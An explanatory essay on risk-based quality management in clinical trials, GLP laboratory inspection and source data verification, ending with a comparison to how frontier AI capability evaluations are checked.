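# Risk-based quality management in clinical trials and its use for checking frontier AI evaluations

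## How clinical trials, laboratory studies and AI evaluations are checked

In risk-based quality management, the sponsor of a clinical trial (the company or institution responsible for it) works out in advance what could seriously harm the participants or the result, and fits the trial's design, controls and checks to those risks. Under the older practice, the sponsor's staff travelled to every hospital and compared every entry in the trial database with the patient's file.

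A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, often at many hospitals and clinics (its sites) that all follow one protocol, the document that sets out the trial's aims and methods. The officials who decide whether to approve the treatment rely on tables and analyses of thousands of measurements that doctors and nurses took at the sites. The guideline ICH E6, which drug regulators in many countries share, sets out Good Clinical Practice (GCP), the international standard for running such trials. The current edition from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), gives the standard two purposes: to protect the rights, safety and well-being of participants, and to make the results reliable.

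Laboratories that test a substance on animals or cells, usually before people take it, follow a different standard, Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), under which an internal unit inspects the studies. Testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities is much newer, and the people who do it are still working out how to check their own results.

### One blood-pressure reading

In an imaginary trial of a blood-pressure drug, a nurse measures a systolic pressure of 152 at the week-12 visit and writes it in the patient's file. That entry is the source record, the original from which all later records of the measurement derive. Under ICH E6 it should be attributable to a person, legible, made at the time, original, accurate and complete, and anyone who corrects it should leave the first figure visible. The nurse and the investigator (the doctor responsible for the trial at that site) are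 the first people who can catch a mistake, and the only people who can catch some kinds. If the cuff was too small for the patient's arm, for example, the file holds a wrong but plausible number, and no later comparison with the file will reveal the error.

A coordinator at the site then types the reading into the case report form, the electronic form that feeds the trial database, under a code instead of the patient's name. Suppose she mistypes it as 125, so that a patient with high blood pressure appears to have normal blood pressure. The investigator should review and endorse the site's data at agreed milestones, and might notice the error then. The sponsor's staff should not change data from the site unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator has agreed to it beforehand. The sponsor should not have exclusive control of the database, since that would allow changes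 nobody could detect. A computer-generated audit trail shows who changed what and when. ICH E6 also advises against unnecessary copying between records. For example, a device can send its readings straight to the database so that the coordinator doesn't have to type them.

Next, the monitor checks the trial while it runs. She works for the sponsor and takes no part in the trial's clinical conduct at that site. If she compares the file with the database, she will find 152 in one and 125 in the other. This comparison is called source data verification (SDV), and the next section covers how much it finds. She can do it at the hospital or through secure remote access to the records, and the current guideline allows her to check only a sample of the data.

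The sponsor's statisticians and data managers can check the same reading without opening the file. In centralized monitoring, they examine the accumulated data from all sites for outliers, missing values, or a site whose patients vary less than patients normally do. They would probably not notice a single 125, because it is an ordinary blood pressure, but they might notice a site that had mistyped or invented many readings.

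Before the final analysis, the sponsor restricts editing of the database. Statisticians then follow a plan for the analysis, and their programming should also undergo quality control. The reading becomes a very small part of an average in the trial report and perhaps in a journal article. An auditor, whom the sponsor appoints from outside the trial, may still trace the reading back to the nurse's entry in the patient's record to check whether the procedures at the site and the sponsor work. An inspector from the regulator may do the same at the hospital, the sponsor's offices or a contractor's. The site must open its records on request to monitors, auditors, inspectors and the ethics committee that reviews the trial. But monitors may check only a sample, and auditors and inspectors choose where to look, so it is quite possible that nobody outside the hospital ever compares this reading with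 its source.

### Monitoring, audit and inspection

In GCP the three words have separate meanings, which everyday English tends to blur.

| Activity | Who does it | What they examine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The sponsor's staff or contractors, with no part in the clinical conduct at the site | Whether participants are safe and the data sound | Throughout the trial |
| Audit | People the sponsor appoints, independent of the trial | Whether the processes for running the trial are adequate | According to the sponsor's audit plan, if at all |
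| Inspection | A regulator | Any records, facilities or other resources it considers related to the trial | When the regulator decides |

A monitor who finds the mistyped 125 has the site correct it and takes steps to prevent a repeat, while an auditor who finds it also looks into why monitoring missed it. The guideline does not require an audit in every trial, but it sets out how sponsors should conduct audits "when performed", in proportion to the trial's risks. Regulators should not routinely request the auditors' reports. According to EMA's text, this preserves the independence and value of the audit function, presumably because auditors write more frankly when they don't expect regulators to read their reports. Regulators may still request a report if they suspect serious non-compliance or if there are legal proceedings.

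The field can also be divided into quality control and quality assurance. Quality control verifies whether the work has met its requirements, for example by comparing 152 with 125 to catch transposed digits. In a trial, it mainly takes the form of monitoring and data management. Quality assurance is the wider set of planned, systematic actions that make a trial and its data comply in the first place, including the search for causes of serious non-compliance. An example is finding out why coordinators at several sites transpose digits and changing the form so that it flags a sudden drop.

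Some of the same terms have different meanings in GLP. "Quality assurance" usually refers to the people who inspect, and "inspection" covers both their internal visits and visits by the authorities. Some national authorities use "inspection" only for their own visits and call the internal ones audits.

### What a GLP quality assurance unit does

Good laboratory practice (GLP) applies to non-clinical safety studies, such as dosing rats for several months and then examining their organs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules in eCFR's *Title 21* cover laboratory studies that support applications to research or market products the FDA regulates. A decision of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires adhering countries to accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and GLP principles.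 An authority may therefore rely on work from a foreign laboratory that its own staff have never visited.

Every GLP study has a study director, who has overall responsibility for its conduct and report. Section 58.35 of the US rules (reproduced by FindLaw) also requires the laboratory to have a quality assurance unit. For any given study, the unit must be entirely separate from the people who direct and conduct it. The unit keeps a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies and a copy of each protocol. It must inspect each study "at intervals adequate to assure the integrity of the study" and sign a record of the date, the phase inspected, the findings and any action taken. It reports problems likely to affect a study's integrity to the study director and management immediately, and also sends them periodic status reports on every study.

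The unit must also confirm that nobody departed from the protocol or the standard operating procedures (the laboratory's written instructions) without authorization. When the study ends, the unit reviews the final report to make sure that it describes the methods accurately and that the results reflect the raw data. The unit then signs a statement, included in the report, that lists the dates when it made its inspections and reported the findings.

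The OECD's principles are similar, as FDA's side-by-side comparison of the rules, *Organization & Personnel*, shows. They add a duty to verify that the study plan contains the required information. The signed statement they require must name the types of inspection and the phases inspected, and it also confirms that the report reflects the raw data. OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022) states that inspectors should be physically present where the work takes place and may use video only in exceptional situations. It adds that they should not correct or modify raw data, and that an incomplete statement can lead an authority to reject the study.

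The quality assurance unit is independent of the study but not of the laboratory, since its staff work for the laboratory and report to its management. In a small laboratory, a scientist may inspect another department's studies if they are unrelated to her own. FDA's *Compliance Program 7348.808* provides for an inspection of each laboratory approximately every two years. FDA investigators audit only a selection of safety studies, whereas the unit is responsible for all of them. For routine inspections, FDA's *Part III*, the instructions to field investigators, requires them to select studies if their assignment does not name suitable ones. One criterion is a study's significance for safety assessment, as with tests for cancer or reproductive harm. Investigators also examine the unit itself, including whether its staff spend enough time on inspections to detect problems in critical phases.

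### How far "every study" is true

The American rule, section 58.35, requires inspection of every study, but not of every dosing or dissection. The laboratory judges which phases to inspect and how often, as long as the intervals are adequate.

The OECD scheme goes further by allowing process-based inspections as well as inspections of particular studies and of the facility. In a process-based inspection, the unit watches a procedure that recurs in much the same form, such as collecting specimens or inoculating cell lines, on a schedule independent of any one study. These inspections are meant for work done so often that inspecting it study by study would be inefficient or impractical. The OECD document acknowledges that some studies may therefore go through their experimental phases without an individual inspection. Some countries' monitoring authorities, however, require the unit to inspect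 part of the experimental work of every study, and treat substituting process-based inspections as non-compliance.

Two restrictions narrow the gap. If a study's validity depends on one phase, the unit should inspect that phase in every study. The unit also keeps inspecting a new or rare procedure in each study until the laboratory has made it routine and is confident that staff carry it out properly.

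The quality assurance unit should inspect every final report that claims Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) compliance, but it does not always have to check all the text and data. For short-term studies, a laboratory may keep the generic text in a general report, which the unit inspects only periodically. For every study, the unit still inspects the supplement containing that study's details and results. If a study has a very large amount of raw data, the unit may examine a sample, following written rules for choosing the sample and handling any errors it finds.

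GLP already contains a good deal of risk-based thinking. The 2022 document lets laboratories set the frequency and depth of inspections according to how likely a problem is, how easily it would be detected and how much damage it would do. In its example, a laboratory labelling specimen tubes replaces identification by hand with a validated bar-code reader. Mix-ups become less likely, so the quality assurance unit can spend less effort on that step. Low-risk areas are still inspected, but less often or in less depth.

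GLP and GCP require different minimum checks. Under GLP, someone independent of each study checks its reported results, or a sample of them, against the raw data. Under GCP, every trial has monitoring, but independent audits depend on the sponsor's audit plan, so a trial may never have one.

### A frontier evaluation in the same terms

A frontier evaluation tests what one of the most capable AI models can or will do, to inform decisions about its safety. Developers evaluate their own models, and outside bodies run other evaluations. One of these bodies is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which is part of the government. Its post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its methods. The institute tested models before and after release for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, the ability to act autonomously, effects on individuals and society, and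 the strength of safeguards against misuse. The post dates from before February 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, and practice may have changed since.

One run of one test can be compared to the blood-pressure reading. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a target computer. Software around the model gives it tools, a prompting procedure and some help with errors. The source record is the transcript, a full record of the run's inputs, outputs, tool calls and score. A program scores the run by looking for the flag. For open-ended questions, a second language model grades the answer against an expert's rubric. The institute calibrated these automatic graders against scores from human experts. Evaluators then combine the scores, compare them with those of people or other models, and write a sentence about what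 the model can do.

As in the trial, errors can enter when the measurement is made or when the result is recorded. A grader that marks a correct answer wrong makes the same kind of error as the coordinator who typed 125, and anyone who compares the score with the transcript can find it. Weak elicitation is like the badly fitting cuff. The prompts, tools or tuning fail to bring out the model's full ability, so the transcript records a genuine failure and the score matches it, but the conclusion about the model is still wrong. The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get the most that a determined user might out of a model. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the tasks they later use for the test.

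Some evaluations produce other kinds of records. In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model by hand and usually try each scenario once, so there is no second run to compare. Human uplift studies measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are the most similar to clinical trials because they have human participants.

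An AI evaluation usually ends in a decision about whether the model's safeguards are sufficient for its release. The institute thought the science was too immature for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe, and it warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

The institute relied mostly on preparation to check its evaluation. Its staff designed, reviewed and approved the experiments and drafted the report before they began setting up the model for testing, so that research directors and external advisers had time to comment. This is close to the GLP unit's verification of a study plan. The post mentions no separate unit that would inspect the runs and compare the final report with the transcripts. Outside testing does not provide this inspection either. An institute that tests a developer's model conducts its own study, which may contradict the developer's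 result but does not inspect the developer's study, and which must itself be checked.

Time is also short. The institute expected a light round of automated tests to take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality assurance and reporting, and the most intensive round to take several weeks. It aimed to start with the quick tests and move to the intensive ones only if the results were concerning or surprising, though it said this arrangement was still a work in progress. This approach matches the amount of testing to the risk, but it doesn't settle how closely the tests themselves should be checked. A laboratory under GLP would have an independent person check every test report, while a trial sponsor under GCP would ask which errors could change the decision and concentrate its checks on those.

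## Source data verification: checking every entry against the original record

Sponsors traditionally had monitors carry out source data verification (SDV) on most or all of a trial's entries, although GCP did not require it (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, 2014).

### A monitor's visit

Monitors usually visit a site before its first patient enrols, at intervals during the trial, and once at the end. The intervals vary a lot. The protocol of one anaesthesia trial, *Comparative efficacy of 2 mL vs. 5 mL 0.375% ropivacaine*, sets at least one visit a month during enrolment, while a low-risk study may get one a year. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) Quality in Clinical Research*, list a monitor's tasks, which in the imaginary blood-pressure trial would come to something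 like this:

1. She checks that the staff are trained and that the log of who may do what is up to date.
2. She looks at the consent forms for the right version, a signature and a date.
3. She opens each patient's file beside the electronic form and compares the entries one by one.
4. She reads the rest of the file for anything that should have reached the database and did not, such as a hospital stay, and for signs that the patient never met the entry criteria.
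5. She counts the trial drug and checks how the site has stored it.
6. She raises a query (a question to the site, attached to the entry) for each discrepancy, and the site corrects or explains it.
7. She writes a report for the sponsor, with the findings and what the site has agreed to do.

Only the third step is strictly SDV. The second and fourth are part of source data review, in which the monitor judges whether the site did the work properly and documented it well enough. For the week-12 reading, SDV checks whether the database shows 152. Source data review checks whether the nurse took the reading at the right visit and as the protocol describes, even if the database has no field for that.

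In practice, a monitor with the file open does verification and review at the same time. Hamidi and colleagues found that published studies often could not separate the two, so some of the errors counted below as found by SDV may have been found by review.

### What the comparison catches and what it misses

Comparing the entries with the original record catches copying mistakes, such as transposed digits, a wrong date, or a value in the original record that nobody entered. Monitors also find missing or wrongly signed consent forms on the same visit, because they read the documents. In *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017) counted 2,961 findings from 214 visits in 43 studies at the University Hospital in Basel. Of these, 49.1% concerned patients' rights, such as a consent form with the wrong date,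 and 46.2% concerned administrative matters, such as a missing CV. Only three findings led to a change in a data point related to a study's endpoint (the outcome it measures). That number is probably too low, because monitors often did not document what the site corrected on the spot, and the hospital had already limited how much data they verified.

An entry passes the comparison if the site faithfully copied a wrong record, such as the reading from the cuff that was too small. Every entry in a trial can match its record even if the protocol is poor, say because it measures blood pressure too soon after the dose, or if the sponsor has sent all the sites the same badly calibrated device. Slides from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, CTTI (2021), quote a 2006 conference talk in which Lörstad called sound trial procedures "vastly more important than absence of clerical errors".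 Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) complain in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* that monitors absorbed in formal SDV often lost sight of systematic problems in how sites ran the study.

Monitors also miss some of the errors that SDV is meant to catch. SDV is a manual task, much like the copying it checks, and Hamidi and colleagues suspect that its error rate is similarly high. They reviewed 28 articles on the quality of SDV and found none that measured its accuracy against a true standard. They observe that trials must keep calibration records for their devices, but nobody asks for equivalent records for SDV.

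### How many entries change

Sheetz and colleagues carried out the largest count of corrections prompted by source data verification (SDV), for TransCelerate BioPharma, a non-profit through which drug companies work on trial methods. They used the software company Medidata's records of 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. The software did not record why a site changed an entry, so they inferred the reason from the timing of the change. They credited a correction to SDV if the site made it while a monitor's query was open, or within a set period after the monitor verified that visit's data, provided no other query explained it.

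Sites corrected 3.7% of entries after first typing them in. Automatic software checks, which flag errors such as impossible dates, prompted corrections to 1.4% of all entries, and reviewers such as data managers and statisticians prompted another 1.2%. SDV prompted the remaining 1.1%, which was the median across trials. The SDV figure was 2.7% in cancer trials and 0.5% in pharmacokinetic trials, which measure how the body handles a drug. The analysis could not distinguish important entries from trivial ones or show how many of the SDV corrections a later reviewer would have prompted anyway.

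The same team asked TransCelerate's member companies what caused the serious problems their own auditors had found. Eight companies reported 1,376 major or critical findings from 2012 to 2014. They attributed 11.4% to SDV, 39.2% to source data review and 28.3% to the investigator's oversight of the site. The team concluded that monitors should spend less time on SDV and more on source data review. That may be right, but the audit figures support it less than they appear to, because if monitors had already verified most entries in these trials, few copying errors would have been left for the auditors to find. TransCelerate was also promoting risk-based monitoring at the time, and three of the authors worked for Medidata.

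### Whether the corrections changed the results

Random errors are as likely in the treated group as in the control group, so they add noise to both averages without favouring either. For this reason, *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* says they do almost nothing to bias a large randomized trial. Researchers could check this in two trials by analysing the same patients with and without source data verification.

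*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared a trial's results with and without source data verification (SDV). The trial compared treatments for advanced cancer in 533 patients at 75 British centres. After recruitment closed, monitors verified the important data for every patient. The team entered the verified data in a separate database and ran the analyses on both the original and verified data. For overall survival, the primary endpoint, SDV corrected the date of death for 13 patients and added 29 deaths, but the hazard ratio (which compares the rate of death between the groups) was 1.18 in both analyses.

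For tumour response, a secondary endpoint, however, the odds ratio in favour of the experimental treatment fell from 2.45 without SDV to 1.67 with it. Both results were statistically significant, but a doctor might well interpret them differently. Most of the change came from CT scans, because the monitors found 125 that the original database lacked and missed 35 that it contained. The monitors also failed to identify four ineligible patients whom the trial team had already found. The paper therefore could not establish that the verified figure was more accurate, and it suggested tracking the expected scans and having a blinded committee read them.

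The second trial, I-SPY COVID, tested 11 drug regimens in 1,111 patients with severe COVID-19. Because of the pandemic, the sponsor did no SDV while the trial was enrolling and relied on a short daily checklist, central review and, at some sites, automatic transfer of laboratory results. A federal funder later asked for extensive SDV. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SDV covered 340,532 data fields from 333 patients, and that sites changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36%. SDV changed the recorded day of recovery for nine patients, by a median of two days, but did not change any recovery to a death or any death to a recovery. It added two adverse events (medical problems during the trial, whatever their cause) that appeared nowhere else in the database, and it did not change the conclusions about any drug.

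The authors had designed the system they were evaluating, and the sites and monitors chose which patients to check. However, the count includes every field that changed during the seven months, whatever the reason, so 0.36% is more likely to overstate than understate the yield of SDV in these patients.

### What it costs

Cost estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Hamidi and colleagues cite 25% to 40% of a trial's cost for SDV alone. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Determining the extent and frequency of on-site monitoring*, cite up to 30% for all on-site monitoring in large global trials. Hamidi and colleagues also cite an estimate that SDV takes 46% of on-site monitoring time. If that is right and on-site monitoring takes 30% of the budget, SDV would account for about 14% of the budget, so the higher figures may well include other on-site monitoring work.

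The monitoring time needed for each useful correction is easier to work out. Suppose the blood-pressure trial has 200 patients with 1,000 entries each. I-SPY COVID and the MONITORING study, described below, each had a little over 1,000 entries per patient. If a monitor needs half a minute per entry, the checks take 1,667 hours, or about 8 hours per patient. That is realistic for time on site. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk et al., 2019) reports that the checks in that cancer trial took 1.2 days per patient. Assume also that the primary endpoint depends on two entries per patient, the first reading and the one at week 12, and that these are wrong as often as any others.

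The first two results columns use measured correction rates from Sheetz and colleagues and from I-SPY COVID. The last column gives I-SPY COVID's actual totals.

| | Example, 1.1% corrected | Example, 0.36% corrected | I-SPY COVID, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries checked | 200,000 | 200,000 | 340,532 |
| Hours spent | 1,667 | 1,667 | 61,073 |
| Corrections | 2,200 | 720 | 1,234 |
| Hours per correction | 0.76 | 2.3 | 49 |
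| Corrections to the primary endpoint | 4.4 | 1.4 | 9 |
| Hours per endpoint correction | 379 | 1,157 | 6,786 |

If the monitor checked only the 400 endpoint entries, she would expect to make the same 4.4 corrections in a little over three hours. Travelling and finding each file would take extra time, but this is the basic arithmetic in favour of targeting.

Source data verification in I-SPY COVID took nearly 11 minutes per field because the total includes travel, meetings, reports and queries. It cost $6.1 million, or about $4,900 per changed field. The hours are partly estimates, since the sites reported their hours in a survey. A sponsor that verified data during the trial might have spent less.

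Sometimes another source provides the same result for less money. Tudur Smith and colleagues estimated that verifying the survival data alone would have cost £21,412, assuming two hours per patient. Obtaining the dates of death from the national register cost about £2,023 and produced the same hazard ratio.

### Targeted and remote verification

In the MONITORING study, Fougerou-Leurent, Laviolle and colleagues (2019, *Impact of a targeted monitoring on data-quality and data-management workload*) compared full SDV with a targeted version in which monitors verified only the key data, but did so for every patient. The study covered 126 patients from six trials and 137,008 entries, of which 18,124 were key data. Data managers then ran the same program on the data from both versions to find missing values and inconsistencies.

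Measured against the fully verified database, 1.47% of entries in the targeted one were still wrong (95% confidence interval 1.41% to 1.53%), or roughly 2,000 entries. Among the key data the rate was 0.78%, or about 140 entries. Monitors had verified the key data under both methods, so some of these differences may have arisen because one monitor caught what another missed. Because the study treated full SDV as correct, its results can't be used to determine which version was right.

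Targeting also moved work from the monitors to the data managers, who raised an average of 132 queries per trial instead of 34. If each query took 15 minutes to handle, targeted SDV still needed less work overall than full SDV. At 25 minutes or more it needed more work, and at 45 minutes it needed 50% more. With 98 extra queries per trial, this implies that the monitors saved between 25 and 41 hours per trial. A sponsor that cuts SDV also has to look at its query process, because slow queries could use up the whole saving.

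A single trial in Japan had a somewhat better result. According to *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan*, sites with full verification and review made 24.3 corrections per patient, and sites that had partly switched to lighter checks made 21.8. On-site work fell from 12.0 to 9.7 hours per patient. When monitors later completed the verification at the lighter sites, they made no corrections in the high-risk category.

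A sponsor can also have monitors check entries against the original records through a secure connection instead of traveling to the site. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, found one pilot study of this for its review *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021). The pilot compared remote with on-site SDV in two trial networks whose remote access differed markedly. Monitors found similar problems with both methods and were about equally able to locate the values they needed. Cochrane rated the certainty of its evidence on targeted and remote SDV as low or very low.

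### The case for full checking

Software can flag a missing week-12 reading because the protocol requires one, but it cannot flag a stroke that the site failed to report, because nothing in the database shows that an entry is missing. Someone has to read the patient's file to find it. In the trials that Sheetz and colleagues analysed, sites entered a median of 7.5% of adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week. For serious events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Some of these entries were probably just late, for example because the site was waiting for a laboratory result. In I-SPY COVID, two of the 198 events in the patients checked were new, which suggests that a daily checklist can catch many of the events that sites would otherwise fail to report.

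Full checking may also deter careless errors and fraud. A coordinator who knows that a monitor will compare every entry has a reason to type carefully, and an investigator who invents a patient has to forge the hospital file too. Correction rates from trials with heavy SDV cannot measure this effect, because the sites expected to be checked. I-SPY COVID is a better test because its sites enrolled patients without any SDV and still made few errors. But those sites also had simple forms and weekly calls with the sponsor, and other trials may have neither.

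Monitoring visits also train staff. A monitor who finds the same error in several files can show the coordinator how to avoid it. Hamidi and colleagues found only two studies that looked at whether SDV improved a trial's quality over time, so the size of this benefit is largely unknown. In I-SPY COVID, an experienced coordinator instead trained each later site by video, helping with its first five patients.

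A monitor who visits the hospital can also check that the patients exist by looking at consent forms, scans and nurses' notes. A database alone isn't enough, because it can hold plausible numbers for people who were never treated. After fraud in a large American group of breast and bowel cancer trials, the National Institutes of Health tightened its monitoring requirements. But on-site visits don't always detect fraud, and in a European stroke trial they missed fabricated data on 438 patients.

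Deterrence, training and proof of existence all require a monitor to visit the site and open files that the site did not choose, but they don't require her to compare every number. A random sample that the site cannot predict might deter carelessness nearly as well as a full check. The possibility of unreported events is a better reason to read whole files, though that is closer to source data review than to SDV.

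Hamidi and colleagues object more generally to reducing SDV because nobody has measured how many critical errors it detects, so a sponsor that cuts back does not know what it is giving up. The same gap weakens the case for full SDV, because checking less may make little difference if monitors miss many errors anyway. The value of SDV seems to depend heavily on how much checking happens before the monitor arrives. In one observational study in their review, which had few earlier checks on its data, the errors found by SDV would have changed the results.

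## How the rules moved from full checking to proportionate checking

Neither FDA's regulations nor ICH E6 ever required sponsors to verify every entry. FDA's regulations require "proper monitoring" and leave the method to the sponsor. Companies settled on frequent site visits and full source data verification (SDV) partly because they believed regulators wanted both. From 2011, regulators tried to correct that belief, first in guidance and later in ICH E6 itself.

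### The early texts and how sponsors read them

FDA's *Guideline for the Monitoring of Clinical Investigations* (1988) described an acceptable way to monitor a trial but let sponsors use other procedures. The monitor should visit each site before the trial and then "frequently enough" to make sure, for example, that the investigator was following the protocol and keeping accurate records. During these visits, the monitor should compare a sample of patient records ("a representative number") with the investigator's reports to the sponsor.

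But FDA also said that personal contact was the most effective way to ensure that investigators met their obligations, and that comparing the data with patient records was the most effective way to ensure the data were accurate. A company whose drug application depended on the trial could easily conclude that doing more of both would be safer.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common guidelines, approved the first edition of its E6 guideline in May 1996. According to FDA's 2011 draft guidance, *Oversight of Clinical Investigations*, this edition advised sponsors to fit their monitoring to the trial's objective, purpose, design, complexity, blinding, size and endpoints, and it allowed less on-site monitoring or none. In 1998 FDA said it would accept different levels of documentation of data quality if the scientific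 evidence was adequate.

Companies made little use of this freedom. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, described an informal industry standard of visiting each site every four to six weeks. At an FDA workshop in April 2003, Robert Temple, director of the agency's Office of Medical Policy, said that a visit every four weeks might not suit large, simple safety trials.

Universities and government bodies already monitored their trials much less than companies did. Some government agencies and groups of cancer researchers visited their sites only once every two or three years, mainly to confirm that a site had the staff, training and safeguards to run trials. Several large trials of heart attack treatments had no regular on-site monitoring, and both regulators and doctors relied on their results. So FDA was accepting data from lightly monitored trials while companies thought it expected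 them to check everything.

### FDA's new guidance, 2011 to 2013

In the 2011 draft, FDA acknowledged that many sponsors had taken the earlier texts to mean that it expected frequent visits and 100% verification in every trial. It withdrew the 1988 guideline and committed to making its inspectors' manuals compatible with the new advice, because sponsors that cut visits need to know that inspectors will not object later.

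FDA took comments until late November 2011 and published the final version in August 2013. According to the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the final text gave more detail on how to carry out risk-based monitoring and more examples of techniques. FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013) recommends that a sponsor proceed in this order:

1. Identify the data and processes that would endanger participants or the result if they were wrong.
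2. Assess what could go wrong with them, how likely it is, how much it would matter and whether anyone would notice.
3. Remove risks where possible, for instance by changing the protocol.
4. Write a monitoring plan for the important risks that remain, with the methods and the reasons for choosing them.
5. State in the plan which findings would change the monitoring of a site, such as an unusual number of protocol deviations.
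6. Revise the plan when new risks appear.

FDA gave body temperature and weight as examples of data that a protocol may require but a sponsor may not consider critical. The sponsor may learn little from checking such data against the source records if a few errors would not affect the trial's outcome and nothing else suggests a problem at the site. But a few errors in the endpoint data, or a failure to report rare but important adverse events, can matter a great deal.

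FDA acknowledged that there were limited data to support any method of monitoring, including on-site visits, and that it had based this advice partly on its own experience with protocols, applications and inspections. It cited a "growing consensus" in favour of risk-based monitoring, but the publications it cited for this included a paper from a drug industry committee and one of FDA's own concept papers. Two studies comparing on-site monitoring with alternatives were still running in June 2013, and FDA changed its advice before either had reported. The change was reasonable because full checking had no better evidence behind it, but the guidance isn't proof that lighter monitoring works.

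Nor did it change the law. FDA's guidance is a set of recommendations, and the regulation still requires only proper monitoring.

### EMA's reflection paper and E6(R2)

EMA's *Reflection paper on risk based quality management in clinical trials* (November 2013) covered all of quality management, starting with the protocol. EMA argued that existing practice was expensive and that its inspectors still found avoidable problems in too many trials. It concluded that practice was "not proportionate to risk nor well adapted to achieving the desired goals".

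EMA asked sponsors to look for risks both in the individual trial, such as a difficult dosing schedule, and in the organisations that run it. Organisational risks can affect many trials at once, for example when data pass from one contractor's computer system to another's. Checks at the hospital could not reveal that a contractor had lost a batch of laboratory results after the hospital sent them.

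ICH brought these ideas into E6 with the second revision, E6(R2), which its regulatory members adopted on 9 November 2016. ICH inserted an addendum into the 1996 text instead of rewriting it. Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *The Impact of ICH GCP E6 Guideline R2 Revisions on Sponsors, Sites* counts 26 changes, including a substantial new section on quality management. Applied Clinical Trials quoted the draft addendum as requiring methods "proportionate to the risks inherent in the trial". Sponsors now had to develop a systematic, risk-based approach to monitoring, which FDA had only recommended.

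*Risk proportionate approaches in clinical trials* (2017) added recommendations under the EU's clinical trials regulation, for use alongside EMA's 2013 paper and E6(R2). FDA returned to the subject in *A Risk-Based Approach to Monitoring of Clinical Investigations* (2023), which contains eight questions and answers. The agency wrote that the sponsor's risk assessment should determine the extent of SDV, and that SDV should concentrate on critical data and processes. If monitors check a sample, the plan should explain how the sponsor chose it and why it is representative. When monitors find an important problem at one site, the sponsor should have a way to determine whether other sites have it and whether the protocol is the cause.

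### What E6(R3) requires

The third revision, E6(R3), is a complete rewrite. According to the British regulator (MHRA, 2023), it is meant to apply GCP to new trial designs and technology and to strengthen the proportionate, risk-based approach. It has eleven principles, an Annex 1 that explains how to apply them, and an Annex 2 for newer kinds of trial. A sponsor may depart from the details in the annexes if it can justify the alternative and still achieves the purpose of the principles.

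ICH's regulatory members adopted the principles and Annex 1 on 6 January 2025. They took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, and FDA published them in September 2025. ICH adopted Annex 2 on 3 June 2026, and it takes effect in the European Union on 15 January 2027. According to ICH, Annex 2 focuses on trials that take place partly away from the usual sites, resemble ordinary care, or use real-world data such as existing health records. The risk-based approach also applies to those trials.

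Principle 6 requires sponsors to build quality into the trial's design and conduct. It defines quality as fitness for purpose, meaning that the data must be good enough for the decisions based on them. The sponsor should identify in advance the factors that the trial's quality depends on, and have ways to prevent, detect and correct serious non-compliance.

Under Principle 7, effort should be proportionate to the risks to participants and the importance of the data, and should not burden participants or investigators unnecessarily. The risks to patients that count are those the trial adds to their usual medical care. If a patient would have had a blood test anyway, using the result in the trial adds little risk to her safety, although a wrong result may still damage the trial. Under the same principle, sponsors should avoid needless complexity and data collection, so the simplest way to reduce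 checking may be to collect less data.

Section 3.10 turns the two principles into a procedure that runs from before the trial until its report. The sponsor identifies risks to the critical factors and judges each by its likelihood, its impact and how easy it would be to detect. The sponsor then sets controls, with tolerance limits for the whole trial where relevant, tells the people who have to act on them, and periodically reviews whether they still work. The clinical trial report has to describe this approach and any important quality problems, including breaches of the tolerance limits, so regulators can read about them after the trial even if they never visit a site.

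Section 3.11 covers quality assurance, audits, quality control and monitoring. The sponsor must write a monitoring plan that gives the strategy, the methods and the reasons for them. Monitors should check the data that the plan ranks as more critical against the source. They may check only a sample, but they may have to change its size and the kinds of data in it if earlier results were poor. For example, they should check a site with four errors in its first twenty entries more closely than a site with none.

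The greatest change in section 3.11 concerns centralized monitoring. Paragraph 3.11.4.2 allows it to reduce site monitoring or to "be used on its own". The table shows how the advice on this has changed since 1996. The entry for FDA's draft relies partly on a summary of it, Policy & Medicine's *FDA Draft Guidance*. The entry for E6(R2) relies on Sweeney's slides on the addendum and a quotation in an article by CluePoints, which sells centralized monitoring software.

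| Text | Could a sponsor rely on centralized monitoring alone? |
|---|---|
| ICH E6, 1996 | Only in exceptional circumstances |
| FDA draft, 2011 | Possibly, but at least one visit per site might still be advisable |
| FDA guidance, 2013 | Ordinarily a mix of both; a plan that relied heavily on centralized monitoring should state when a visit would be needed |
| ICH E6(R2), 2016 | Where justified, with the reasons on record |
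| ICH E6(R3), 2025 | Yes, if it suits the trial's risks and the plan gives the reasons |

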